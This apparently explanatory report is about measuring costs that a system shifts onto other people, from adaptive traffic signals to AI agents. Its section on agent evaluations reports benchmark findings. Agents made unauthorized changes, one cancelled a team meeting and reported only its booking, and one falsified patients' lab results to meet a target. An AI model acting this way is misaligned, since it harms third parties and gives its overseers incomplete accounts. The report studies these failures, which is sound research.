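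The result also depends on how the city weights different people's time. Pedestrians wait in the rain and breathe exhaust fumes, so a city might give their time extra weight. The net gain disappears if a pedestrian's time counts for about 2.1 times as much as a driver's. It also disappears if buses raise the average on the neighbouring roads to 1.9 people per vehicle. The city should choose its weights before the trial, because afterwards each side could pick weights that favour it.

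### A total, a limit or both

The eight hours that pedestrians lose could mean 20 extra seconds for each of 1,440 people or five extra minutes for each of 96. The total is the same in both cases, so evaluators can distinguish them only by looking at individual waits, for example by checking them against a maximum like the one Minnesota sets for its ramp meters.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models on two-player games, scores outcomes in three ways. The utilitarian score adds the players' payoffs. The Rawlsian score is the lower of the two payoffs. The Nash score multiplies the players' gains above their lowest possible payoffs. The main results use only the utilitarian score because the three largely agree.

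The three scores can disagree in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will give way. The utilitarian score often rates the outcome where one driver gives way the same as the outcome where both do, while the other two scores rate the second outcome higher. Displaced costs resemble this case because one group gives way so that another can go faster. A total alone is therefore a poor guide to fairness.

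A limit alone is not enough either, because it would allow a system that adds a minute to everybody's trip. It is better to report both the total, which shows whether the system saves time overall, and the limit, which protects the people who lose most. The limit should apply to each approach at each time of day, because an average can hide a loss like the one at Denbigh Boulevard in Virginia.

Reporting both also shows how much the limit reduces the saving. If a maximum wait cut the saving in the invented account from 8.9 to 6 person-hours a day, the council could decide whether protecting those drivers and pedestrians was worth losing 2.9 person-hours a day.

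### When to stop and how long to follow up

The city should decide before the trial what result would end the deployment, because once it has paid for a system and announced it, officials have reasons to interpret an unclear result favourably. For instance, it could agree to keep the new signals only if, after 12 weeks, the estimated net gain exceeds its margin of error and no approach has an average wait more than 30 seconds longer than before. The invented account would fail this test. The city should also specify what happens if the signals fail, such as a longer trial or a return to the timed plan.

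Some results, such as a queue that blocks a fire station, should end the trial at once. The evaluator should also test what happens when part of the system fails. FHWA warns that some adaptive systems can get stuck in one phase for long periods. It recommends leaving days with incidents out of the averages but still studying how the system responded to those incidents.

A system that passes the test still needs later checks because its benefits may fade. In Champaign, most of the first-year improvements did not last, and in the French job experiment, the advantage was gone after 12 months. Costs can also appear late, as they did in the Cursor projects, so a follow-up should measure every group again, not only the users.

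### Agent evaluations that score side effects

Several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 test how an agent affects other people while it completes a task. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a displaced cost. It has 268 cases in which an agent needs something another task is already using, such as disk space, a graphics processor or a meeting room. One automatic check records whether the agent finished its task, and a separate one records whether the other task still works.

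In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and the other task failed. One agent cancelled a team's recurring meeting to book the room for a client, then reported only that it had made the booking. In 31.9% of the runs where an agent succeeded at another task's expense, its final message mentioned neither the conflict nor how it had handled it. Telling agents not to affect existing tasks made this less common but did not prevent it.

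*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorized, and software compares this list with what the agent changed. Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. About half of the runs with unauthorized changes had effects visible outside the organization.

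In many of these cases, the request had two possible meanings and the agent should have asked before acting. Without them, the share among successful runs falls to 4.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorized changes in 5.5% of runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%, although they achieved the goal about equally often (86% and 91%). In a smaller test with three models, requiring confirmation cut unauthorized changes by 52–71% but lowered the success rate by 13–17 percentage points.

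*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models performance targets that conflicted with rules protecting other people. One agent had to invite 50 patients to a clinical trial but found only 30 who qualified, so it altered the laboratory results of the 25 who did not. The share of runs with serious violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok-4.20.

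#### Permission and harm

An evaluation should score both whether an agent had permission and whether it caused harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) argues that scoring only consequences misses agents that exceed their authority without visible damage, even though they can lose the user's trust. For displaced costs, scoring only permission is the more important error, because an agent can harm others while staying within its permissions, as the overspent refund budget shows.

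*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests whether agents stay loyal to their user when they deal with other people, for instance in negotiations. Users want that loyalty from an agent that negotiates a bill, but a perfectly loyal agent could still impose large costs on everyone else.

Some evaluations identify who is harmed. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), which tests attacks on web-browsing agents, separates harm to users, sellers and the platform, and finds large differences between them that a single success rate does not show. *ATBench* (2026) has categories for harm to public services and for unfair allocation of resources, which could help an evaluator list the affected groups.

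#### What the evaluations leave out

None of these evaluations calculates a net effect in a common unit. Suppose an agent saves its user 10 minutes by cancelling a meeting, and eight people each spend five minutes rearranging it, for a net loss of 30 minutes. ClashBench would record a finished task and a failed one, whether the meeting had two participants or 200.

The failure rates also do not measure how often such harm happens in real use. Xie and colleagues built a conflict into every case, whereas most real tasks may involve none. Li and colleagues state that their benchmark cannot estimate how often incidents occur in deployment. The tests end when the task does, so they miss work that reaches a maintainer months later. They also mostly examine one agent or a small group at a time, while a reviewer may receive changes from hundreds of agents. Finding these costs requires a trial among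 the people who work with the agent.

### Where to look first

Evaluators cannot measure everyone, but they only need enough information to tell whether the unmeasured groups could change the decision. A quick way to check is to multiply the number of people in a group by the largest plausible loss per person.

In the invented account, the net gain is 8.9 person-hours a day. A quiet crossing with 50 pedestrians a day, each losing at most a minute, would add less than one person-hour of delay, so a rough count is enough to estimate the total. A parallel road with 6,000 vehicles a day, each delayed by 20 seconds, could add 43 person-hours, so the evaluator should measure it carefully even if nobody has complained about it. A quiet crossing may still need a quick check for very long waits, because a small total can include a large loss for a few people.

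The same approach works for software agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) estimates expected harm by multiplying the probability of failure by exposure, the agent's authority to act, and how far an error spreads, then adding up the results for everyone the action reaches. These quantities are hard to measure exactly, but rough estimates can show where to start.

Suppose 30% of a coding agent's changes are untidy enough to take one reviewer five extra minutes each. The expected loss is 1.5 minutes of working time per change. If one change in 1,000 breaks a shared database and stops 40 people from working for four hours, the expected loss is 9.6 minutes per change. The evaluator should start with the database, although a small test would probably never show that failure. Restricting the agent's access may also take less effort than measuring how often it goes wrong.

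These guesses can be wrong, so evaluators should spend part of their budget measuring places chosen at random. Measuring a few randomly chosen junctions would have let the Virginia researchers test their assumption that the unmeasured side streets were like the measured ones. A company could likewise ask a random sample of employees who don't use its agent how much time they spend correcting the agent's work or waiting for it.
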